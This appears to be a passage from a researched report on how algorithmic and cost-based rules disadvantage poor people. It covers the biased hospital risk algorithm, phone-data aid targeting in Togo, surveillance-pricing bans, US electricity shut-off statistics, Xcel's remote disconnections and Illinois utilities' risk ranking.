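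Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. They received more emergency care and dialysis, and less surgery and specialist care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated how sick they were. An auditor who checked only whether the algorithm predicted cost accurately would have found almost nothing wrong.

To measure the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new algorithms on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of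 active chronic conditions.

The rise to 46.5% comes from the simulated replacement. Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect, nearly doubling the share of Black patients. People sometimes confuse these two results. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to changing the target.

The patients whom the cost-based algorithm put in the top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by predicted illness. A hospital that cares only about finding expensive patients would therefore keep the original target. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programs do not reduce all kinds of costs. They mainly prevent the sudden crises that lead to very expensive care, so total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital that wanted to save money.

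Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random from patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made the group 29.2% Black.

This study measured differences by race, not by income. Its researchers suggest poverty as one explanation for the gap in spending, since poor patients may lack transport, child care or time off even when they have insurance. They also suggest discrimination and distrust of doctors. The study can't separate these causes, so it doesn't show how much a low income alone would lower someone's score. It does show that a system can rank people by money while its users believe it ranks them by need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the algorithm had not broken any regulator's rule.

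Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis, though the evidence is limited. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for comparing how well a model can learn from different groups' data. Among high-risk patients, it found a clear difference between Black and White patients when the target was total or avoidable costs, but no significant difference when the target was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained with every target. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) used the same care-management score to test a method for finding smaller groups of patients whose illness a model predicts badly. Its patient data were synthetic, so it tests the method more than it adds evidence about real patients.

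*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original finding concerns one algorithm at one medical center and may not apply everywhere. It adds that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a fairer and more accurate version. The caution is fair about the exact numbers, but predicting cost was widespread. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

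### People who leave no record

Changing the target from cost to illness helps only people whose illnesses appear in the data. Someone who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses on record and looks healthy by either measure. Everyone in the 2019 study had insurance. A person without insurance would have had no claims for the algorithm to use, and so no score.

The same difficulty affects programs meant to help poor people. In 2020 Togo's government and the charity GiveDirectly used mobile-phone records to choose recipients for emergency cash payments. Togo had no up-to-date register of poor households, and surveying everyone would have been slow, so researchers surveyed a sample and trained a model to predict how poor someone was from patterns in their phone use. The payments were also sent by phone.

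Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) evaluated this use of phone data in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*. It wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing recipients by where they lived. It left out 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register at the time.

But those averages don't help someone without a phone. The model could not rank a person who had no records, however poor that person was. A better model would not have helped, because the data contained nothing about that person. A program can reach such people by registering them in person and paying them in cash, which costs more per recipient. If its managers judge it by cost per person reached, they will have a reason to skip this step. A program meant to help people with no money can therefore lose some of them because they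 spend nothing on the service that produces the data.

### What surveillance-pricing rules cover

Lawmakers have paid more attention to personalized prices than to any of these other problems. In the United States, using personal data to charge customers different amounts is usually called surveillance pricing. By late 2026, American rules either required sellers to disclose the practice or banned it.

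Since November 2025, New York State has required sellers that use personal data to set individual prices to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data", according to the National Law Review. Customers who read this do not learn whether their price is higher or lower than other people's, or why. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a draft policy in August 2026 that would also require disclosure in some circumstances.

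Some state legislatures have gone further and voted to ban surveillance pricing. New York's became the third to do so in June 2026, after Maryland's and Connecticut's, according to EPIC's *New York Becomes Third State to Pass Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. Loeb & Loeb's *One Fair Price Act New York's Developing Approach to Surveillance Pricing* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one. Only the state's attorney general could bring cases, because negotiators removed a provision that would have let individuals sue, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026).

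Seattle's ban on surveillance pricing became law in October 2026. On November 12, the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for a ban with fines of up to $1,000 per violation, as Smalley (2026) reported in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*. In mid-November the bill was awaiting the mayor's signature and would take effect a year after becoming law.

These rules govern how a seller sets a price, not whether people can afford it. Disclosure would not change the outcome of the ten-buyer example unless some buyers refused to buy in protest. An effective ban would make the seller return to a single price of $60. The five buyers with the highest limits would together get back their $100, but the four who would pay between $20 and $50 would lose the product. The $10 buyer and the person with no money would go without either way. Real sellers cannot personalize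 prices perfectly, so the actual loss of access would probably be smaller. A ban would help poor customers where a seller uses data to charge them more because they have nowhere else to go.

Both New York bans allow ordinary discounts, which could preserve some access. The city council's examples include loyalty programs and discounts for veterans and students, none of which depends on low income. The state bill also exempts prices that federal or state law requires or expressly authorizes, which would presumably protect reduced utility rates for poor households. But the bans do not require anyone to offer a discount, so a shop that charges everyone the same price complies with all of these rules, even if many people cannot afford it.

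## Electricity shut-offs for unpaid bills: how many, who and with what effects

Electric utilities usually charge households published rates, so a ban on personalized prices does little for someone who can't pay the bill. A household that falls far enough behind gets a final notice, and if it still doesn't pay, the utility may cut off its power. Until 2026, nobody had a reliable count of how often this happened in the United States.

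The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA) published the first national count of shut-offs in April 2026, in its *2024 Residential Utility Disconnections Report*. It found that utilities disconnected residential electricity customers 13.4 million times in 2024 because of unpaid bills, sent 94.9 million final notices and made 11.4 million reconnections. With 143.0 million residential customers, that is about nine disconnections for every 100 customers and one for every seven notices.

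### How the survey counted

Congress asked for the survey in its 2023 budget. EIA required utilities to report how many notices, disconnections and reconnections they made in each month of 2024, and utilities serving 93.5% of customers responded. EIA could not simply add up existing state records, as it explained in its justification for the project, *Residential Utility Disconnections Survey* (2024). It found no such records from regulators in 31 states. In five of the 11 places where it could compare state records with a pilot survey, the numbers of disconnections differed by more than 20%, though most of these comparisons involved only one company.

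The survey counted disconnections, so a family that lost power in March, June and October appears three times. The number of customers who lost power during the year could be anywhere from about 1.5 million to 13.4 million. The upper figure, 9.4% of customers, assumes that every disconnection hit a different customer. The lower figure is the number of disconnections in October, the busiest month, and assumes that few customers lost power twice in one month.

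Before the count, the National Energy Assistance Directors Association (NEADA) had estimated that 3.5 million households lost power at some point in 2024, according to CBS News' *Americans are facing power shutoffs and mounting debt as energy costs surge*. This estimate and the new total are consistent if the average disconnected household lost power almost four times. An older household survey gives some support to a figure in the low millions. The review *Energy, Poverty, and Health in Climate Change* reports that 3% of American households were disconnected in 2015, which would be about 4.3 million of today's customers.

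US utilities cut off electricity more than 13 million times in 2024, according to Skibell (2026), in *Utility power shutoffs exceed 13 million in 2024*. That was almost 50% more than the roughly 9 million a year that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, had expected. Coffey (2026), in *New Data Shows Utilities Carried Out 15.1 Million Shutoffs in 2024*, includes gas disconnections in the larger total, so a household that lost both services may count twice.

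### The same debt in different places

Coffey calculates that Oklahoma had 33.2 shut-offs for every 100 electricity and gas customers, followed by Texas with 25.2 and Alabama with 22.3. Rates vary far more between individual utilities than between states. The rates below come from *New nationwide data reveals utility specific disconnection information*, an analysis of the EIA data by the Energy and Policy Institute, which campaigns against utilities' political influence.

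| Utility | Owner | Disconnections per 100 customers in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Kentucky RECC | Its customers | 86 |
| Public Service Company of Oklahoma | Investors | 58 |
| Huntsville, Alabama | The city | 53 |
| CenterPoint, Houston | Investors | 38 |
| Florida Power & Light | Investors | 23 |
| Los Angeles | The city | 0.07 |

The profit motive alone cannot explain this spread. South Kentucky RECC is a cooperative, and the Huntsville and Los Angeles utilities are city-owned. Poverty also seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Huntsville and Los Angeles. In 2023 Los Angeles moved to stop disconnecting low-income and elderly customers, and its utility made only 954 disconnections the following year. A publicly owned utility that has to cover its costs may treat customers who can't pay in much the same way as a private company would, unless someone gives it a different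 rule.

### What the survey left out

EIA did not ask how long homes stayed without power, and the reconnection count is only a rough guide. Utilities made 2.0 million fewer reconnections than disconnections in 2024, but this gap does not show how many families remained without power. Some may have moved, and others may have got their power back in January. A home that lost power in 2023 and stayed without it throughout 2024 would not be in the 2024 disconnection count.

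NEADA's director, Mark Wolfe, told CBS News that most people get their power back within a few days. Older figures from Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, show that about 75% of disconnected customers were reconnected within 12 months. Together, these figures suggest that a large minority go without service for a long time or never return to the same account.

When EIA asked for public comments on its plans for the survey, 67 of the 70 substantive responses supported it, and 32 of those asked for more data. Supporters included consumer advocates and state and federal officials. Twenty-three respondents wanted figures by zip code or census tract. Others wanted to know how much customers owed, how long disconnections lasted, who the customers were and whether utilities had offered them payment plans. EIA replied that these questions would burden utilities too much or that it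 had not tested them. Three utility trade groups opposed even the shorter survey, partly because they feared people would misinterpret the results. EIA estimates that this version takes a utility about two hours a year.

These gaps limit what anyone can ask a system to minimize. Suppose a regulator tells a utility to minimize its unpaid bills plus a charge of $100 for every disconnection. Household C loses power for ten days and another household loses it for three hours, but each adds $100 to the total. Reconnecting C on the second day would not lower that charge, so the objective does not favor doing it.

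A charge of $10 per hour without power would come to $2,400 for C's disconnection and $30 for the other. To calculate this, the utility would need to record when the power went off and came back. It could assume an average length instead, but then reconnecting C sooner would still not reduce the charge. Utilities with remotely operated meters probably have the exact times already. Hours without power would still be an imperfect measure of harm, since three hours without it in a heat wave may be worse for an elderly person than three days without it in mild weather for a healthy one.

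### Who loses power

Some states publish enough detail to show where disconnections happen. *The incidence of extreme economic stress* (Cicala, 2021) used records from the two largest electric utilities in Illinois, covering about five million customers in more than 1,300 zip codes. Cicala matched the number of disconnections in each zip code with census data on its residents, and used a statistical model to separate the influence of race from that of income, age and household size.

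In October 2018 and 2019, the estimated odds of disconnection were 3.9 times as high in an entirely Black zip code as in one with no Black residents but otherwise similar characteristics. For Hispanic residents, the ratio was 5.7. Only about 0.4% of customers were disconnected in an average October, so these ratios correspond to increases of 0.8 and 1.2 percentage points in the disconnection rate.

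The odds of disconnection were also 2.3 times as high in a zip code where every household earned less than $15,000 as in one where every household earned between $35,000 and $75,000, though the estimate is imprecise. This difference disappeared in October 2020, during the pandemic. Cicala attributes the change to a ninefold expansion of bill assistance for poor customers and more disconnections in middle-income areas. If he is right, the effect of low income on disconnection depends partly on how much help is available.

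The study does not show that the utilities discriminated. Cicala could not see anyone's bills or payments, and he notes that his results are consistent with companies looking only at who had fallen behind. Families with the same income can have very different savings, which may explain some of the racial gap. As with the hospital algorithm that predicted costs, a rule based only on money can produce a large racial difference without using race.

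*Assessing demographic vulnerability and weather impacts on utility disconnections in California* (2024) used zip-code data from four of the state's largest utilities. The researchers' summary, *A Data-Driven Look at Utility Disconnections* (Kleinman Center for Energy Policy), reports that in California, too, racial gaps in disconnections remained after they accounted for income, housing conditions and the share of income that households spent on energy.

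Hot weather can also cause households to fall behind on their bills. *High temperatures and electricity disconnections for low-income homes in California* (2022) followed 300,000 low-income households from 2012 to 2017. Each additional day that reached 95°F raised a household's electricity costs for that billing period by 1.6% and its risk of disconnection 51 to 75 days later by 1.2%. Households do not choose the weather, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between neighborhoods.

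The households in UCLA's *Low-income households more likely to have power disconnected after hot summers* were all Southern California Edison customers with incomes below twice the federal poverty line. Their average summer bill was about $102, and each 95°F day added $1.60. Ten such days would add $16 and raise the risk of disconnection by about 12% in relative terms, for example from 1 in 100 to about 1.1 in 100.

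The delay between hot weather and the shut-offs that follow matters more than the size of the effect. A household may run its air conditioner in August and lose power over the unpaid bill in October, when a rule against shut-offs on hot days no longer protects it. This delay may contribute to the national peak in shut-offs in October, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) suggests that the peak probably reflects state bans on shut-offs at other times of year.

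### What happens to people's health

In 2018 Arizona Public Service cut off power to Stephanie Pullman, a 72-year-old woman near Phoenix who owed $51. She had cardiovascular disease, the temperature reached 107°F, and she died. A medical examiner attributed her death to heat exposure, according to the news outlet SAN (2025). This single case does not show how often heat deaths follow disconnections over small debts.

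In surveys, households struggling with energy bills report skipping food and medicine, or keeping their homes at unhealthy temperatures. These findings are correlations. Illness can make people lose income and fall behind on bills, so sick people would be more likely to lose power even if disconnections did no harm to their health.

The closest thing to causal evidence comes from the pandemic, when some states temporarily banned shut-offs and others did not. Duke University researchers used these differences to estimate that the bans reduced COVID-19 infections by 4.4% and deaths by 7.4%, as S&P Global (2021) reported. They estimated that a nationwide ban from March to November 2020 could have reduced deaths by 14.8%. States that banned shut-offs may also have taken other precautions, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. The percentages don't apply to disconnections in an ordinary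 year, because the study concerns an infectious disease while people were trying to stay at home.

Studies of power outages come closer to isolating the effect of losing electricity. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home* found that, after Hurricane Irma, residents of nursing homes that lost power had 24% higher odds of dying within a week and 12% higher odds within 30 days. Residents' debts did not determine which homes lost power, which removes one source of bias, but those homes may also have suffered more damage. The review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* describes research that found about 90 excess deaths in New York City during the 2003 blackout, an increase of 28%.

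A citywide blackout also stops elevators and subways, closes pharmacies and delays ambulances, while a person whose power is cut off over a bill can still go to a neighbor's house or an air-conditioned library. But a utility usually restores power after a blackout whether or not anyone pays, and a disconnected household has to find the money, so it is hard to say whether evidence from outages overstates or understates the danger of billing disconnections. The studies strongly suggest that losing power can kill frail people, but none gives a national death toll for shut-offs.

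There is better causal evidence on housing. Lodermeier (2023) studied state rules that stop utilities from cutting off heat in winter, using differences in the rules' dates and comparing neighborhoods by the share of income spent on energy. The rules reduced eviction filings by 4% in neighborhoods where that share was high, and filings did not appear to jump when the protection ended. Being able to delay the energy bill seems to have helped people pay the rent. Unpaid bills can also make it harder to find a new home. The Philadelphia Inquirer described a couple in temporary housing who owed $1,035 for electricity and kept finding rental listings that excluded anyone with an unpaid electric bill.

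### The utilities' case

Pepco and Dominion Energy, two utilities in the Washington area, both described disconnection as a "last resort" when WTOP (2026) asked about the federal count. The argument for disconnection is that electricity costs money to supply, and somebody has to pay. Regulators normally set rates to cover a utility's expected costs, including bills it doesn't expect to collect, so other customers bear much of the cost of unpaid bills. Some of those customers are poor too.

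The Illinois records suggest how large this cost could be. At the end of 2020, after months of restrictions on shut-offs, residential customers of the two utilities owed nearly $150 million. If nobody paid any of it, spreading the loss over all 4.9 million customers would cost each one about $31, once. That is a real expense for a poor household, but it is small compared with the harm of living without power for a long time.

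This calculation leaves out the utilities' second argument, that the threat of a shut-off makes people pay or seek help. Without the threat, many more customers might stop paying, and the cost to everyone else would grow. There were seven final notices for every disconnection in 2024, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that most customers who got one paid in time, though many of them might have paid late anyway. In Illinois, average overdue balances at Commonwealth Edison rose by 65% between December 2019 and December 2020, but the pandemic also cut people's incomes. Neither figure shows how many people would stop paying without the threat.

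The threat of disconnection can only work on someone who has a way to get the money. A collections supervisor at PSEG Long Island, a New York utility, reportedly told an audience that "people think much better in the dark", according to the Energy and Policy Institute, which quotes *The New York Times*. A shut-off might prompt action from a customer who has forgotten a bill or does not know about an assistance program. Household C has no money, so disconnecting it would not collect the debt, though it would save the utility the cost of supplying more power.

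It may also be possible to get people help without cutting off their power first. Illinois, for example, later used utilities' disconnection lists to find households for debt relief.

Consumer advocates often argue that shareholders should absorb unpaid bills. Coffey cites an estimate that 2% of corporate utilities' dividends would cancel all the country's utility debt, which looks much too low. Investor-owned utilities made about $52 billion in profit in 2024, and 2% of that is roughly $1 billion. CBS News reported that nearly one household in 20 was in collections or seriously behind on utility bills, with an average overdue balance of $789, which implies a total of more than $5 billion. Shareholders could still pay part of this debt, but the cost would not be negligible.

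### Newer figures and the cost of data centers

The federal count covers only 2024, and disconnections appear to have risen since then. Con Edison, which serves New York City, cut off almost 168,000 customers in 2025, according to figures NEADA collected before the year ended. Con Edison had reported less than a fifth of that number for 2024. Residential electricity prices rose by 10.5% nationally between January and August 2025, which could hardly cause such an increase alone. A change in how the company collected debts seems a more likely explanation. NEADA expected the number of households losing power nationally to rise from 3.5 million to 4 million, according to S&P Global's *Utility bill debt, service shut-offs set to rise* (2025).

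More Ohio households lost power over unpaid bills in the year to summer 2026 than in previous years (Kasler, 2026, *More Ohio households lost power because of nonpayment in the last year*). In Homestead, Florida, a crackdown on overdue bills coincided with the hottest part of the summer, after debts had built up during years of rising energy costs and pandemic-era limits on disconnections (Douglas, 2026, *In South Florida, a Crackdown on Overdue Electricity Bills*). Late payment can also make the next bill harder to pay. One family in Tulsa, Oklahoma, received a bill of more than $1,370, including a $598 deposit that the utility required because they had paid late before (Horsley, 2026, *Soaring summer power bills spark protests — and even disconnections*).

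Many people blame data centers for higher electricity bills. A study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) found that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs associated with AI data centers and their energy use. However, Neuman (2026) explains in *AI data centers* that it is hard to tell how much residential customers pay for data centers and how much they benefit from them.

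A data center adds costs to the grid but also helps pay for it. Suppose a grid costs $100 to run and its customers use 100 units, so the cost per unit is $1. A data center then buys another 50 units. If it needs $30 of new equipment, the cost per unit falls to 87 cents. If it needs $80 of new equipment, the cost rises to $1.20, unless the utility makes the data center pay for its own equipment. The effect on households depends on the local grid and on how regulators divide the bill. Higher interest rates, natural gas prices and repairs to old power lines have also pushed up costs, so not all of the increase in electricity prices can be attributed to data centers.

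Any increase in energy prices that reaches households will hurt poor ones most. Low-income households spend on average 8.6% of their income on energy, nearly three times the share other households spend. A 10% price rise would therefore cost them almost 0.9% of their income, compared with about 0.3% for other households.

Virginia, which has many data centers, had the highest disconnection rate of the 23 states with data for 2024, according to Energy Justice Lab (2025). Dominion alone disconnected customers there 339,000 times, probably many of them more than once. The lab's website includes an argument that data center growth will make the problem worse. That seems plausible if data centers raise household bills, but we cannot tell from the 2024 figures how many of those disconnections they had already caused.

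## What changes when shut-off decisions are automated

Cutting off a household's power used to require sending a worker to the home. A utility with digital meters can do it remotely, and some utilities use software to rank customers for disconnection. These tools change which customers a utility finds it worthwhile to disconnect, even if its aims stay the same.

### A revenue rule for shut-offs

Suppose a utility wants only to collect as much money as it can. It should disconnect a customer when the chance that the shut-off brings payment, multiplied by the debt, exceeds the cost of disconnecting.

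In a hypothetical example, a customer owes $200 and a shut-off has a 20% chance of bringing payment, so the expected payment is 0.20 × $200 = $40. If the shut-off requires a $50 visit, the utility would lose $10 on average, so it leaves the power on. If it can send a $2 remote command instead, it expects to gain $38 and turns the power off. At the same 20% chance, replacing visits with remote commands lowers the debt above which a shut-off is profitable from $250 to $10.

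The rule leaves out the harm to the household. If the shut-off cost the household $150 in spoiled food and missed work, counting that loss would turn the $38 gain into a $112 loss. The cost of the visit used to protect this household, but only by accident, since it protected an empty apartment just as much as a home where someone depended on a medical device.

The chance in the rule is the amount by which a shut-off raises the customer's chance of paying, because some customers would have paid without one. The table shows three invented customers who each owe $200.

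| Customer | Chance of paying with the power on | Chance of paying after a shut-off | Expected gain before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot the bill | 95% | 99% | $8 |
| Short of money until payday | 30% | 50% | $40 |
| Household C, with no income | 0% | 0% | $0 |

If disconnecting a household requires a $50 visit, the utility would disconnect none of these households. If it requires a $2 remote command, the utility would disconnect the forgetful customer and the one waiting for payday. Household C would keep its power if the utility considered only the debt, but disconnecting C also saves the cost of supplying it. If that cost is $1 a day, the savings would cover a visit in 50 days and a remote command in two.

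### Xcel's remote shut-offs

Xcel Energy, Minnesota's largest electric utility, began disconnecting customers remotely in May 2023, after state regulators let it skip the home visit. It cut off electricity or gas to 52,549 households in 2024, more than three times as many as in 2019, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Xcel is cutting power to Minnesota homes in record numbers* (2025). Xcel used to disconnect fewer than 10% of the customers it could have disconnected, but in 2025 it disconnected 29%. The newspaper reported that Xcel was now cutting off people it would once have left alone because disconnecting them wasn't worth the cost, which is what the revenue rule predicts.

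Xcel also points to debts from the pandemic, when Minnesota temporarily banned disconnections. Customers with overdue bills owed an average of $270 in 2019 and nearly twice that between 2021 and 2024. Federal heating aid shrank in 2023, and inflation raised household expenses. Other large utilities in the state also disconnected more households than before the pandemic. Minnesota's investor-owned utilities cut off gas or electricity to more than 85,000 households in the first ten months of 2024, more than in any full year since at least 2015, according to MPR News' *As costs rise, number of Minnesotans losing heat, electricity spikes* (2024).

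Larger debts would increase shut-offs under the revenue rule too. Doubling the debt in the example raises the expected gain to $80, enough to justify a $50 visit. So the rise in Xcel's total does not by itself show that remote switching caused it.

The share of eligible accounts that were disconnected is more informative, because an increase from just under 10% to 29% would roughly triple disconnections even if no more customers had fallen behind. The comparison is rough, since larger balances could also have led Xcel to pursue a bigger share of eligible customers.

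Xcel's remote switches are in its electric meters, so gas customers provide a useful comparison. In 2025 Minnesota's electric customers owed about as much in total as before the pandemic, yet utilities disconnected more of them. Gas customers owed slightly more than before, but utilities disconnected them at about the same rate. These figures come from *Commissioner Sullivan receives Transmission Champion award*, an early 2026 newsletter from the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission. If debt alone explained the rise in electric shut-offs, gas shut-offs should have risen too. However, the shut-offs may themselves have reduced electric debt by making people pay or by closing their accounts.

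The evidence suggests that remote switching caused a substantial part of the increase, but it doesn't show how large a part. In February 2026 the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission ordered Xcel to resume visiting each home before disconnecting it for nonpayment, which makes the cost of a visit part of the shut-off decision again. The order may provide a better test, because if shut-offs fall while debts stay the same, it will be hard to blame the earlier increase on debt alone.

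### Faster reconnection and better meters

Xcel replies that remote switching also lets it restore power faster and more cheaply. Shorter shut-offs are a significant benefit. Another utility, Minnesota Power, can reconnect customers within minutes at no charge, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Website updates*.

But a fast switch helps only customers who can meet the utility's terms. Jossi reported in *As utility shutoffs soar in Minnesota, Xcel Energy agrees to consumer protections* that Xcel had required customers to pay half their balance before it would reconnect them. Disconnected customers owed an average of $441 in October 2024, half of which is about $220. Under those terms, Household C would still be without power, however quickly the meter responded.

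Xcel shut off Casie Lowen's power in St. Paul in May 2025, after she fell behind following the birth of a baby, health problems and a breakup. Xcel wanted $450, the amount she told The Minnesota Star Tribune she lived on for a month. Food in her refrigerator spoiled, and she risked eviction because her lease required her to keep her service on. Xcel restored her power about a day later, once she had lined up government aid and agreed to a payment plan. Under the revenue rule, this shut-off would count as a success, even if she could have received the same aid with her power still on.

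Xcel argues that a new ban on shut-offs could hurt poor customers. It says that during the pandemic ban, these customers were less likely to use payment plans and assistance programs, and many built up debts too large to repay. This is a reason to contact them early, but it doesn't show that disconnecting them is the best way to do so.

Digital meters have other benefits. Meeks, Pless and Wang (2026), in *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?*, estimated their effects on American utilities from 2007 to 2017 by comparing changes at utilities that had installed them with changes at those that had not yet. Electricity losses, the gap between the power a utility supplies and the power it bills for, fell by about 4% on average and almost 6% after three years. These are relative changes, so a utility that had been losing 5.5% of its power would lose about 5.2% after three years.

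Revenue rose by 0.9% on average and 1.7% after three years. Some of this gain probably comes from more accurate bills, since old meters slow down and may record too little. Some may come from acting against theft and nonpayment. The study did not isolate shut-offs, so the gain does not measure what utilities earn from them. In Texas, power outages also became about 7% shorter, though no less frequent, which helps poor households that still have service.

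### Who was already losing power

University of Minnesota researchers Bhavin Pradhan and Gabriel Chan studied Xcel's disconnections between 2017 and 2021, before remote shut-offs began. Customers in communities of color were more than three times as likely to lose power over unpaid bills as those in predominantly White neighborhoods, according to Jossi's *Minnesota advocates push for pause on utility shutoffs*. The disparity remained after the researchers accounted for income, home ownership and housing age.

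Xcel attributed the disparity to deep economic and social causes outside the energy system. The researchers said their findings did not necessarily imply deliberate bias. The disparity existed before automation, so automation could not have caused it, but it could make the consequences larger. Suppose a utility disconnects 1% of customers in one neighborhood and 3% in another. If cheaper shut-offs triple both rates, the ratio stays the same, but the gap grows from two percentage points to six.

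### Errors in the account

The revenue rule also depends on the utility knowing what the customer owes. Billing complaints from Xcel customers rose from 210 in 2019 to 1,191 in 2024, according to the Citizens Utility Board of Minnesota's *Investigation into Xcel Energy*. If a bill is wrong, a remote system could disconnect someone over a debt that does not exist. The complaint figures do not show whether or how often this happened.

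In November 2026 the state's regulators ordered an independent audit of Xcel's billing and customer service (MPR News, *State utility regulators scold Xcel executives, order audit amid surging billing complaints*, 2026). At the hearing, a commissioner played a recording of a call about a customer whose income had fallen after a death in her family. A mediator from the commission told Xcel that the customer could pay $300 that day and $300 each month. The agent refused, and a supervisor suggested that the mediator was probably a friend pretending to be one. Xcel apologized. Its staff had turned down immediate payment, so a narrow focus on revenue does not fully explain what went wrong.

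### Risk ranking in Illinois

Some utilities use predictions about payment to decide how quickly to act on unpaid bills. Utility Analytics Institute's *Reducing Bad Debt & Collections Costs with Predictive Analytics* (2019) describes a "propensity-to-pay" model, which ranks customers by how likely they are to pay once they have fallen behind. A utility can send gentle reminders to customers who will almost certainly pay, and it can contact the others sooner, use blunter language and send a truck earlier to disconnect them. The model can give different scores to two customers who have both paid every bill on time.

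In 2023, Chicago's Commonwealth Edison (ComEd), Ameren, Peoples Gas and North Shore Gas were all ranking customers by risk. All four used the same outside company to help calculate the scores, while Nicor Gas had its own system. The scores drew on information such as payment history and how long someone had been a customer, according to *Utilities must be transparent about secret ‘risk ranking’ of customers*, a Chicago Sun-Times editorial based on the newspaper's reporting.

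ComEd could disconnect its riskiest customers 16 days after flagging them, while lower-risk customers had 40 days. For someone paid once a month, 40 days always include at least one payday, but 16 days include one only about half the time. ComEd had also been targeting its highest-risk groups once they owed $100, while waiting until its two lowest-risk groups owed $300. It had dropped that difference by the time the editorial appeared.

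The utilities said that their rankings were fair and accurate, and that other customers end up paying for unpaid bills. Acting early is reasonable because it can keep a debt from growing. But a customer's risk of not paying is different from the chance that a shut-off will make them pay, so a risk ranking can direct the fastest shut-offs at the people least able to pay. In the table of invented customers, household C is the riskiest and would be shut off first, though this would collect nothing. The forgetful customer is the least risky and needs only a reminder.

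Customers could not find their score on their bills, so they had no easy way to challenge it. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, reported that ComEd disconnected 4.1% of its customers in six Chicago areas, including Englewood and South Shore, during a period ending in October 2020, compared with 1.1% across its whole territory. Differences in unpaid bills could produce such a gap even without the scores, so these figures don't measure how much the scores contributed.

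By the time of the editorial, the Illinois Commerce Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, had begun examining their collection practices. ComEd said it was working with the state to automate a pause on disconnections for customers waiting to hear about federal energy aid. The timelines may have changed since 2023.

### Using the same prediction to offer help

A prediction that someone won't pay is also a sign that they may need help. David Kolata, then head of the Illinois Citizens Utility Board, argued that utilities should use such findings to "help, not hurt" vulnerable customers. A utility could respond to the prediction by offering a payment plan, checking whether the household qualifies for aid or pausing the shut-off process.

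Helping a household get aid might even bring in more money than shutting off its power. Suppose a $10 phone call gives household C a 30% chance of getting a grant that covers its $200 debt. The expected gain is 0.30 × $200 − $10 = $50, compared with $0 from shutting off the power. These numbers are invented, but aid often goes unclaimed. Jossi reported that only 20% of eligible Minnesota households took part in the state's energy assistance program. The program pays energy companies directly, and its benefits averaged $550 per household, according to MPR News. The program usually has less money than people need, so a utility could not rely on it for everyone.

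Mistakes also do less damage when a prediction triggers help. A wrongly flagged household gets an unnecessary phone call instead of a shut-off. The utility might still want a different model, because the customers least likely to pay are not always the ones who qualify for aid.

Xcel has tried giving help without waiting for people to apply. By mid-2026 it was sending automatic monthly bill credits to about 17,000 customers in 63 small census areas, and it reported that disconnections among them had declined, though the renewed requirement for home visits may have contributed. In June 2026 the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission also approved automatic enrollment in one of Xcel's bill assistance programs.

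Regulators can also change what a utility earns money for. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2022) describes two measures that Illinois utilities proposed. ComEd's would reward or penalize the company based on its success in cutting, by about 2% a year, the share of customers with debts more than 90 days old. Ameren's would count its contacts with customers at risk of disconnection. Both give the utility a reason to pay attention to customers who are behind on their bills, but neither directly measures whether those customers keep their power. Depending on how its measure treats closed accounts, ComEd might improve its result by closing accounts instead of helping people pay, and Ameren could contact many customers without solving their problems.

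### Prepaid meters

Prepaid electricity customers buy credit in advance, and the meter can cut them off automatically as soon as it runs out, so the utility doesn't need to predict who will pay. *Optimal Energy Rationing for Prepaid Electricity Customers* (Marathe and Roald, 2023) cites estimates of between 1 million and 2.5 million prepaid accounts in the United States.

These programs often target people with low or moderate incomes. Customers can make small payments and avoid credit checks and deposits, which may be the only way for someone with a poor payment record to get service. But they may pay more for electricity, each disconnection and reconnection can cost them up to $75, and they may get no warning before a disconnection. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 83*, which contains the state's utility rules, requires utilities to call residential customers with a warning at least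 48 hours before a scheduled disconnection, unless the utility has no phone number for them.

Marathe and Roald designed a program that helps prepaid households avoid running out of credit. The household ranks its appliances, and the program spreads the household's credit over the days until the next payment. Each appliance has a cutoff, and when the day's remaining credit falls below that cutoff, the program prompts the household to switch the appliance off. The objective is to maximize the share of time that appliances are available when people want them, with more weight on higher-ranked appliances.

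In the researchers' test data, a refrigerator used 41 kilowatt-hours in 30 days, an air compressor 28, a microwave 3.6 and a washing machine 2. Suppose the household can afford only 50 of those 74.6 kilowatt-hours. With normal use, its credit would last about 20 days. A simpler version of the tool, described in *Energy Management for Prepaid Customers* (Marathe and Roald, 2024), prioritizes appliances that provide the most value per dollar of electricity. It would keep the refrigerator, microwave and washing machine running all month and cut back the air compressor.

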